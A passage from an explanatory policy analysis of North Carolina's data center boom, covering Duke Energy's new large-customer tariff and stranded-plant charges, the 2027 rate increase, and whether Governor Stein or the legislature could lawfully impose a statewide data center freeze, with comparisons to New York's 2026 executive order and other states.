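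| Leaving | Could pay 25% of remaining electricity costs | Possible charge for unneeded power plants when the contract ends |
| New power plants | Left out | Security for that charge; formula undecided |

The last item is the most important change. Duke calls a plant "stranded" when the customers it was built for no longer need it and Duke has not yet recovered its full cost. Data centers will have to provide security for a stranded-generation charge, so that Duke can collect if they leave such a plant behind. If NC WARN described the October deal correctly, the Commission added this protection to fill the gap NC WARN had complained about.

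How much protection the generation charge provides depends on a formula that doesn't exist yet. A charge equal to a plant's entire unrecovered cost would shift most of the risk to data centers, while one that assumed Duke could easily find new customers might be very small. Duke said it was still assessing the parts of the orders on transmission costs and the generation charge. It is also unclear whether the Commission kept the 25% exit terms.

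The clean energy groups welcomed the tariff but opposed the orders overall. Rawe reported in *Duke Energy’s N.C. Customers to See Rate Increase* that they complained the tariff covers only some large customers and leaves a stakeholder process to settle who pays for grid upgrades and power plants. The tariff would apparently not cover a factory that uses as much power as a data center, although the factory could leave other customers with the same costs.

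Contracts that companies have already signed may be a bigger gap. Duke said on November 5 that these contracts covered about half of its 15.4-gigawatt pipeline of late-stage projects. The pipeline includes factories and probably spans all six of Duke's states. If the new schedule applies only to later contracts, customers will have to rely on confidential terms for many of the projects most likely to be built.

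The Commission also declined to create a "clean transition tariff," which would let a large customer pay for new clean power on Duke's grid. Canary Media's *North Carolina utility regulators punt on clean transition tariff* reported that the Commission had put off the idea before. Moore said such a tariff would take the risk of paying for those plants "completely off of other ratepayers." That is optimistic, because a data center that pays for solar power still needs other plants at night. But the tariff would come closer than the approved schedule to meeting the pledge that companies will build, bring or buy their own power.

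### A data center that uses half its power

A data center might sign a 15-year contract for 200 megawatts but never use more than 100. Its bill would have two main parts. The energy charge covers the electricity it uses, including fuel. The demand charge is based on the highest rate at which it draws power, and helps pay for power plants and lines. The 75% minimum applies to the demand charge.

Suppose the demand charge is $15 per kilowatt each month, a round number chosen for illustration:

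| Case | Demand billed | Demand charges per year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all 200 megawatts | 200 megawatts | $36 million |
| Uses 100 megawatts, no minimum | 100 megawatts | $18 million |
| Uses 100 megawatts, 75% minimum | 150 megawatts | $27 million |

The minimum covers half of the shortfall. Duke would still be short $9 million a year, or $135 million over the contract, compared with full use. Other customers might have to cover that in a later rate case, unless Duke sold the spare capacity to someone else. The minimum also makes developers less likely to reserve twice the power they need, which should make Duke's forecasts more accurate.

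The contract's length matters at least as much as the minimum. A gas turbine like the one the Commission rejected would be roughly the right size for this data center. If Duke recovered the turbine's $584 million cost evenly over 40 years, about $365 million would still be unrecovered when the 15-year contract ended. The data center could leave that cost behind even if it had used every megawatt and paid every bill.

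The stranded-generation charge matters because without it, the contract would cover only the first 15 years of a 40-year plant. A new tenant or another data center might well take over the power, and then nobody would have to pay the charge. But households shouldn't have to bear the risk that no one does when the company that wanted the power can provide security.

### How much of the 2027 increase is due to data centers

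The new rates are due to take effect on January 1, 2027. For a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, Duke estimates:

| Utility | Added to monthly bill in 2027 | Further increase in 2028 | Total by 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke Energy Carolinas | $6.53 | $4.66 | $11.19 |
| Duke Energy Progress | $9.62 | $5.89 | $15.51 |

By 2028 that is $134 a year at Duke Energy Carolinas and $186 at Duke Energy Progress. The Commission approved $496 million in extra revenue for Duke Energy Carolinas and $338 million for Duke Energy Progress, a little under half of what Duke first requested. Duke must refund customers with interest if it doesn't finish planned infrastructure on time.

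The settlement removed the costs that are easiest to trace to large customers, but those costs are small. A utility typically collects around 11 or 12 cents a year for each dollar of new equipment, to cover profit, interest, taxes and depreciation. At that rate, the three connection projects would have cost customers about $20 million a year, or 4% of the Duke Energy Carolinas increase. A proportional share of the $11.19 would be about 45 cents.

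Data centers may be responsible for some of the rest. Focal News reported that Duke told regulators it needed the money to keep up with a growing population and with demand from businesses, including manufacturers and data centers. A new transmission line can serve all three, and no public breakdown shows how much of the increase each one caused. But data centers are unlikely to be the main cause so far. Those operating in the state at the end of 2025 had a capacity of 800 megawatts. At 75% of capacity, they would use about 5 million megawatt-hours a year, roughly 4% of the electricity North Carolina generates. Most of the gas plants that Duke wants for future data centers won't open until the 2030s.

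Duke's profit has a larger effect on current rates than the connection projects. The clean energy groups wanted a 9.1% return on equity instead of 9.8%. Shareholders finance 53% of the two utilities' combined rate base of about $43.5 billion, so the difference is worth about $161 million a year before taxes, eight times the yearly cost of the three projects.

The groups also argued that the Commission assigned households too much of the grid's cost. This could raise residential bills even without more data centers. Some low-income customers face a much larger increase than anyone else. Claire Williamson of the North Carolina Justice Center said that 87,000 customers' bills could rise by $52 on January 1 if Duke let its Customer Assistance Program end. The new orders include $20 million from Duke's shareholders for customers who need help, but advocates called that inadequate.

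### Past bills and future bills

Fuel has raised bills more than data centers have in recent years. Stein's energy task force reported that average electricity bills in North Carolina rose about 22% from 2020 and that nearly two-thirds of recent increases came from fuel, especially natural gas, according to Particle.news' *North Carolina Task Force Warns of Rising Power Bills*. If fuel accounted for the same share of the whole rise since 2020, everything else, including data centers, storms and an aging grid, added about 8 percentage points. Duke recovers most fuel costs through a separate yearly adjustment, so the November increase does not include them.

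The outlook is different, with the task force projecting that bills could rise another 40% to 60% over 15 years. Data centers made up about 30% of the new projects on Duke's list but around 80% of the list's expected demand, according to the Particle.news summary. The North Carolina League of Conservation Voters' *Energy Task Force Identifies Drivers for Increasing Energy Bills* attributes rising bills to gas costs and data centers. The two are connected because building more gas plants to meet demand leaves customers more exposed to the price of gas.

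Heilman wrote in the November ad announcement that data centers are notorious for "repeatedly driving up power bills." In North Carolina, that claim is more accurate as a prediction than as an account of what has already happened. The 70% increase in NC WARN's October headline is more than the task force expected from all causes combined over 15 years.

### The $50 billion estimate

The News and Observer, a Raleigh newspaper, reported in November that the governor's office had estimated data centers could cost consumers $50 billion by 2050. That is about $2.1 billion a year if spread evenly from 2027 to 2050. Dividing the yearly cost by all the electricity the state now generates gives 1.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $16 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The actual effect on households would depend on how much of the cost businesses paid and how the spending was spread over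 time.

The $50 billion estimate may come from the scenarios that Energy Futures Group modeled for the governor's office in October. If it is the difference between two of them, it depends heavily on how many data centers Energy Futures Group assumed would open, and also on gas prices and the cost of building new plants.

The meaning of the $50 billion figure also depends on whether it is the cost of serving data centers or only the part that other customers would pay. Data centers would pay much of the cost of serving them through their own bills. Any estimate of what other customers would pay assumes a particular set of rates, and a strict tariff could make that amount much smaller. The Commission's unfinished formula for power plant costs could therefore change the estimate by billions of dollars.

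## Whether a statewide freeze is lawful and what it would achieve

Stein almost certainly can't impose NC WARN's proposed freeze on his own. He could delay some large data centers through state permits and stop his administration from recruiting them, but only the legislature could halt new data centers of every size statewide for two years. Heilman wrote that NC WARN wants Stein to use his "authority and political power," but Stein has less authority than political power here. This conclusion rests on a reading of North Carolina's constitution and statutes, and a court could disagree.

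### What an executive order could do

Article III of the state constitution gives the governor the executive power and the duty to "take care that the laws be faithfully executed." Stein can therefore direct how the departments he runs, including Environmental Quality and Commerce, apply the law. He can't write new law, because Article I, Section 6 keeps the legislative and executive powers separate. Section 7 forbids anyone to suspend a law, or stop carrying it out, without the consent of the people's representatives. If a statute entitles a company to a permit once it meets certain standards, an order to withhold that permit for two years looks a lot like suspending the statute.

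An executive order also wouldn't bind the cities and counties that approve most data centers. They get their zoning powers from the legislature, and Stein has no say in how they use them. Even if he ordered a moratorium on "any and all" data centers, a county could still issue a building permit for one. The Utilities Commission doesn't answer to him either, though he could ask it to pause new connections, as the Public Staff did in June.

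### State environmental permits

Permits are Stein's best legal tool. General Statute 143-215.108 requires an air permit for equipment that emits pollutants, which generally includes the diesel generators at a large data center. Without that permit, a data center can't run its generators, even if the county has approved everything else. Some sites also need state permits for stormwater, wastewater or damage to wetlands. Stein appoints the secretary of the department that handles these applications. Duke's gas plants need air permits from the same department.

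However, a blanket hold on data center permits would be easy to challenge. G.S. 150B-44 lets an applicant ask a court to order action when an agency delays unreasonably. G.S. 150B-18 bars an agency from enforcing a policy that works like a rule unless the agency has adopted it through formal rulemaking. The Environmental Management Commission, a separate board, makes the air and water rules, and G.S. 150B-19.3 generally stops it from making them stricter than federal rules on the same subject.

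Ordering closer scrutiny would carry less legal risk for Stein than a freeze. The department could ask every applicant whether the equipment is for a data center, hold more public hearings, and study what happens when all the generators on a site run at once. That would probably delay developers by months rather than years, and it would do little about small data centers that need few state permits.

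### Emergency powers

The section of North Carolina's emergency law titled *Gubernatorial or legislative declaration of state of emergency* lets the governor declare an emergency if he finds that one exists. A statewide declaration expires after 30 days, or after 60 if the Council of State, a group of elected officials, concurs. Only the legislature can extend it further. A two-year freeze would last about 12 times as long as Governor Stein could keep a declaration in force without the legislature.

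Getting even 60 days could be difficult. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Article 1A* lists nine officials on the council besides the governor. In 2024 voters elected five Republicans and four Democrats to those offices. Stein would need at least one Republican to agree, or to miss the 48-hour deadline for replying, because the law treats silence as agreement.

The bigger problem is that a building boom isn't an emergency under the law, which defines one as severe damage, injury or loss, or an imminent threat of it, from causes such as weather, accidents, disease and technological failure. A data center that a county has approved after a public hearing doesn't fit that definition. A severe drought might, but an order based on a drought would have to deal with water use and would be hard to defend once the drought ended. A declaration for only part of the state has no 30-day limit, but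 it would still require an emergency.

### Recruiting and tax breaks

Stein could meet one of NC WARN's demands, at least in part, without anyone else's approval. He could tell the Commerce Department to stop recruiting data centers and to ask the same of the Economic Development Partnership, which recruits companies under a contract with the department. G.S. 143B-428 gives him an argument for doing so. It makes it state policy to recruit "environmentally sound" industry, with an emphasis on high wages, and Stein could decide that data centers powered by new gas plants don't qualify.

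This probably wouldn't stop many projects. Counties could keep offering property tax grants, as Richmond County did for Amazon, and Duke could keep signing up customers. Commerce would still have to certify data centers for the equipment tax exemption, because the legislature set the criteria. Stein's June tax plan would have ended new applications for the exemptions after 2026, according to WFDD. That change needed a vote of the legislature, which kept the equipment exemption.

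Stopping Duke from recruiting would be even harder. The Utilities Commission could refuse to let Duke charge customers for recruiting, but Stein can't order a private company to stop talking to potential customers.

### New York's executive order

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the country's first statewide data center moratorium, Executive Order No. 62, on July 14, 2026. It is the obvious model for the freeze NC WARN wants from Stein, but it does much less than the group demands in its petition.

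The order requires New York's Department of Environmental Conservation to pause applications for permits to build or expand data centers that use, or could use, at least 50 megawatts, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). It applies only to discretionary permits, meaning those that officials can refuse or put conditions on. Routine approvals continue, as do applications that the department had declared complete before July 14. The order also exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, while NC WARN's petition has no such exemptions.

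Hochul did not pause local permits, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) noted that a data center of more than 50 megawatts may be able to go ahead if it needs only local approvals. Still, that threshold covers most of the capacity developers have proposed. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) put pending requests to connect to the state's grid at nearly 12 gigawatts as of May, more than 8 of which were added in 2025.

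New York's pause has no fixed end date, though news reports usually call it a one-year moratorium. It lasts until the state's Department of Public Service finishes an environmental impact statement on data centers' energy and water use, air pollution, noise, and effects on disadvantaged communities. Law firms disagree about the deadline for that statement. Kosek and Lee (2026) wrote in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that the department has 12 months, while Davis Wright Tremaine found no deadline in the order. Hochul's office expects the process to take about a year.

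The order also gave officials a way to identify data centers that applicants don't describe as such. Kosek and Lee noted that the environmental department can require any applicant to state in writing whether a project involves a data center before the department treats the application as complete. Stein's officials could probably ask applicants the same question.

#### The legal basis

Hochul tied her pause to the State Environmental Quality Review Act, the law under which New York is preparing the impact statement. The act already requires agencies to consider environmental effects before making discretionary decisions, so she can argue that the state is waiting for a review rather than ignoring its permit laws.

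Her authority is still open to question. Davis Wright Tremaine listed several unsettled issues, including whether a governor can suspend permit processing, whether the order creates new requirements without formal rulemaking, and whether developers who have already invested heavily have a right to continue. The firm was unsure whether anyone would challenge the order in court, and no challenge seems to have made the news since.

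Stein would have a weaker case. North Carolina has an Environmental Policy Act too, but since 2015 it has generally applied only to projects that spend more than $10 million of public money or disturb more than 10 acres of public land. A private data center on private land would rarely qualify, so Stein couldn't defend a freeze by saying he was waiting for a review the law requires. He would also have to show that the freeze didn't violate the constitution's ban on suspending laws.

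#### What has happened since July

New York's legislature had passed its own moratorium bill on June 4, covering data centers of 20 megawatts or more for a fixed one-year term. Hochul's office said she chose an order because it was faster and that she might still sign the bill (Hughes and Chayes, 2026, *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*). The bill was still awaiting her decision on September 2 (Hughes, 2026, *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*).

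DLA Piper explained that the bill would exempt a data center whose construction had begun, but the order has no such exemption. The order's effect on a project depends on whether the state had declared its permit application complete. A developer that had started building but still needed another state permit could therefore be unable to proceed.

New York's utility regulators must hold a technical conference by December 31, 2026, and publish a proposal for connecting very large electricity customers by February 12, 2027. WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026) reported that Hochul also wants lawmakers to repeal the sales tax exemptions for massive data centers.

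### Other states

Oregon is a closer parallel to North Carolina. Its governor, Tina Kotek, endorsed a moratorium in September, according to OPB's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026). But she acknowledged that she couldn't impose one without the legislature, according to Direct Message News' *Oregon's governor just froze all data center deals on state-owned land* (2026). She instead stopped new leases, easements and permits for data centers on state property through July 2027. A freeze on private land will have to wait for a bill in 2027, which nobody had drafted by mid-September.

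Stein could follow Kotek's approach by endorsing a freeze and ordering what he can. The same order would achieve little in North Carolina unless developers want state land. Amazon, for example, bought its Richmond County site from the county.

Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, proposed rules for data centers in September but did not propose a pause, according to *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan* (Willis and Wintrode, 2026).

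Maine nearly enacted a moratorium before New York did. *‘New York will lead the way’* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Governor Janet Mills supported the idea but didn't sign the bill because it made no exception for a $550 million plan to turn a closed paper mill into a data center. North Carolina would face the same problem with Richmond County, which lost its textile jobs and is now the site of Amazon's project. A freeze might not pass without an exception for struggling areas, but that exception would allow data centers in some of the places where developers most want to build them.

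Arizona's three-year moratorium, which Governor Katie Hobbs signed in June as part of the state budget, applies only to new sales tax exemptions for data centers. Companies can keep building if they pay the tax.

### The legislature and the October coalition

North Carolina's legislature, unlike Stein, could suspend both local and state approvals, because it gives cities and counties their zoning powers and writes the state's permit laws. Its main limits would be property rights under the state and federal constitutions.

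The proposals in the two states differ a lot in scope:

| Proposal | Who would impose it | Data centers covered | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York executive order | Governor (in force) | 50 megawatts or more | Until the state finishes its study |
| New York bill | Legislature | 20 megawatts or more | 1 year |
| North Carolina House Bill 1189 | Legislature | 100 megawatts or more | 2 years |
| October coalition | Legislature | Hyperscale | 2 years |
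| NC WARN petition | Governor | Any size | 2 years |

House Bill 1189 would have stopped permits while researchers studied large data centers' effects on the grid, water supplies, power bills, noise and nearby property values, according to Carolina Journal. The bill never left the House Rules Committee. The House passed Senate Bill 730, which would require minimum payments in utility contracts and tell regulators to set water-use standards, but has no freeze. That bill had been stuck in the Senate Rules Committee since June 8.

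The coalition that announced its demands on October 13 seems to have understood this better than NC WARN. Moody reported that Piedmont Environmental Alliance, Yadkin Riverkeeper, No Data Center Rural Hall and the Carolina Federation asked state lawmakers for the freeze. They limited it to hyperscale projects, which makes it similar to House Bill 1189.

The Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, also wants a two-year moratorium. In *North Carolina AI Roadmap Falls Short on Protections and Inclusivity*, the group criticized the AI council that Stein set up, none of whose 25 members represents an environmental group. It saw little interest among legislators in regulating data centers, especially after they ended the tax exemption for electricity.

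The legislature elected in November 2026 doesn't meet until January 2027, so it hasn't taken a position. House Bill 1189 and Senate Bill 730 expire with the old session, so supporters will have to file new bills. Stein could help by recommending legislation, as the constitution allows, and by endorsing a bill, campaigning for it and signing it. He could also call a special session with the Council of State's advice, but he couldn't make lawmakers vote for a freeze.

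Stein doesn't seem to have said publicly whether he supports a moratorium. He has proposed making data centers pay taxes and cover the cost of their power, which suggests he would rather set terms for them than stop them.

Public opinion may push politicians toward a freeze. Sataua cited a national Reuters/Ipsos poll in which only one in three Americans approved of the speed of data center construction and most opposed having one built in their own community. But someone could oppose a data center nearby without wanting a statewide ban, and be happy for another county to have it.

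### Would a freeze be a good idea?

The best argument for a freeze is that rules written later may not apply to data centers approved now. Under G.S. 143-755, a developer who applies for a state or local permit before the rules change can choose the old rules. Any large project that applies before the state has rules on noise or water could therefore avoid them permanently. The Center for Progressive Reform says North Carolina has no environmental regulations specific to data centers.

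Two years is a reasonable time for that. The first 150 days weren't enough for Charlotte to write its own rules, and New York expects to need about a year for its study alone. But the time is useful only if someone is required to do the work. House Bill 1189 included a study. NC WARN complains in its petition that data centers are spreading faster than anyone can study them, but none of its five demands is for a study.

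A statewide freeze would also stop projects from moving from one county to the next. The Center for Progressive Reform calls the local moratoriums a "whack-a-mole" response that leaves some communities with the burdens. Hochul's office made a similar complaint about New York's "patchwork" of local pauses. But a statewide freeze would overrule counties that want data centers. Richmond County's commissioners voted for Amazon's project, and a county like it might reasonably object to losing the next one because Charlotte needs more time.

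#### Lost investment

Opponents of a freeze say companies would invest elsewhere. In New York, Stacey Sikes of the Long Island Association, a business group, told Hughes and Chayes that the global race for AI "will not pause for New York." Mark McManus, who leads a national plumbers' and pipefitters' union, accused Hochul of "taking her ball and going home."

They have a point, and it is stronger against a freeze than against higher taxes. Stein's office found that data center companies care more about getting power quickly than about tax breaks, so they would move to avoid a two-year wait. Some might come back in 2029, but others would have signed contracts in Georgia or Virginia by then.

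The loss is hard to estimate. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) put the development that Hochul halted at $10 billion. At the prices North Carolina's Commerce Department uses, the equipment alone for 12 gigawatts of data centers would cost $42 billion to $64 billion, so the $10 billion must cover only a small part of New York's queue, perhaps the projects closest to construction. Many of the rest might never have gone ahead.

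North Carolinians would lose mostly construction work and property tax revenue, since data centers employ few people once they open. That loss could still matter a great deal to a poor county.

#### Projects that move to another state

If a data center moves to Virginia, North Carolina avoids the noise, the water use and the cost of new power plants. The benefit to the climate is much smaller, because a gas plant in Virginia warms the planet as much as one in North Carolina. NC WARN's climate argument therefore depends on how many projects a freeze would cancel rather than move.

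A freeze in North Carolina alone might do less to slow Duke's expansion than NC WARN hopes, because Duke's two utilities there also serve parts of South Carolina and use the same power plants for customers in both states. A developer could move a project from Charlotte to a site half an hour south and still ask Duke for the power. Regulators would assign more of the cost to South Carolina customers, but Duke would have nearly the same reason to build a gas plant.

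#### Property rights

A two-year pause on new projects probably wouldn't violate the federal Constitution, though landowners could argue that it takes the value of their property without compensation. In 2002, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on development around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking that required payment. Courts look at the circumstances, including how much the owner has lost and what the owner reasonably expected when buying the land.

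Developers who have already spent money on a project have a better case. Eco Tip West, which is suing Chatham County over its moratorium, says it has invested $11 million in a 750-megawatt project on land zoned for heavy industry, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). It claims vested rights, meaning a legal right to finish the project under the rules in force when it got its approvals. The lawsuit could show how North Carolina judges view a developer who spent millions before a pause began, but it won't settle what the legislature can do.

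#### A narrower remedy

The Utilities Commission's new rate schedule could solve much of the cost problem without stopping construction. Jon Sanders of the John Locke Foundation told Carolina Journal that he wants to go further and let large users "build, bring, or buy their own power" so that they bear the risk themselves.

Sanders would be right that a freeze is unnecessary if power bills were the only concern, because a good tariff protects households for as long as the data center operates, not just for two years. But the Commission hasn't finished its formula for the cost of power plants, and a company that supplies its own power may use gas turbines. A tariff also doesn't reduce fan noise that keeps neighbors awake. Lawmakers could address noise and water use through a bill like Senate Bill 730, but they haven't done so since that option became available in June.

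A short freeze on very large projects, with a study and a deadline, is therefore easier to defend than the one in NC WARN's petition. It would cover the data centers that cause most of the concern while letting hospitals and universities keep building server rooms.

### Projects already approved or under contract

A freeze would have the least effect on the projects that are furthest along. If the legislature used the same exemptions that apply to local moratoriums, data centers with building permits or approved site plans would go ahead.

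If House Bill 1189's freeze, with its 100-megawatt threshold, had applied to the four projects that Charlotte city staff knew about in June, it would have stopped none of them. PowerHouse and Digital Moore's Chapel are big enough, but the city had already approved their zoning plans. Digital Uptown and American Tower are far below the threshold. NC WARN's version has no size threshold, so it would have covered American Tower's 3-megawatt project, which the city had paused anyway.

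Lawmakers could also try to stop approved projects, as Heilman seems to suggest by demanding a freeze on "current data center development." That would invite lawsuits from companies that had already bought land and started building, and the state might have to compensate them.

A freeze might delay only part of Amazon's campus in Richmond County. The company could probably finish buildings that already have permits, but the full campus will take years, and later buildings may need new permits. New York's order covers expansions, and a similar law in North Carolina could delay those later buildings. A freeze through 2028 would also leave Amazon only two years to meet the 2030 deadline for its county tax grants, although the $1 billion it must spend by then is a small part of its plan.

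A freeze could stop a company that has a contract with Duke for power but no permit to build. The 200-megawatt data center in the earlier example owes Duke at least $27 million a year in demand charges. If the state blocked construction for two years after those payments began, the company would owe at least $54 million for power it couldn't use. If its contract excused it from paying, Duke would be short that amount and might ask other customers to cover it. Kosek and Lee advised owners and contractors in New York to check what their contracts say about delays and events beyond their control. Duke's contracts are confidential, so North Carolina lawmakers would need to ask Duke what its contracts say about these before passing a freeze.

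The effect on Duke's building plans would take years to show. PowerHouse got its zoning approval in 2023 and expects to finish its first building in April 2027, almost four years later. On a similar schedule, a data center approved in early 2027 would open around the end of 2030, and a two-year freeze would push that to around the end of 2032. Duke plans to add its new gas plants between 2030 and 2033, so that delay could let it postpone some of them. It would still need power to serve new residents, factories, and every data center approved before the freeze, and to replace the coal plants it plans to close.
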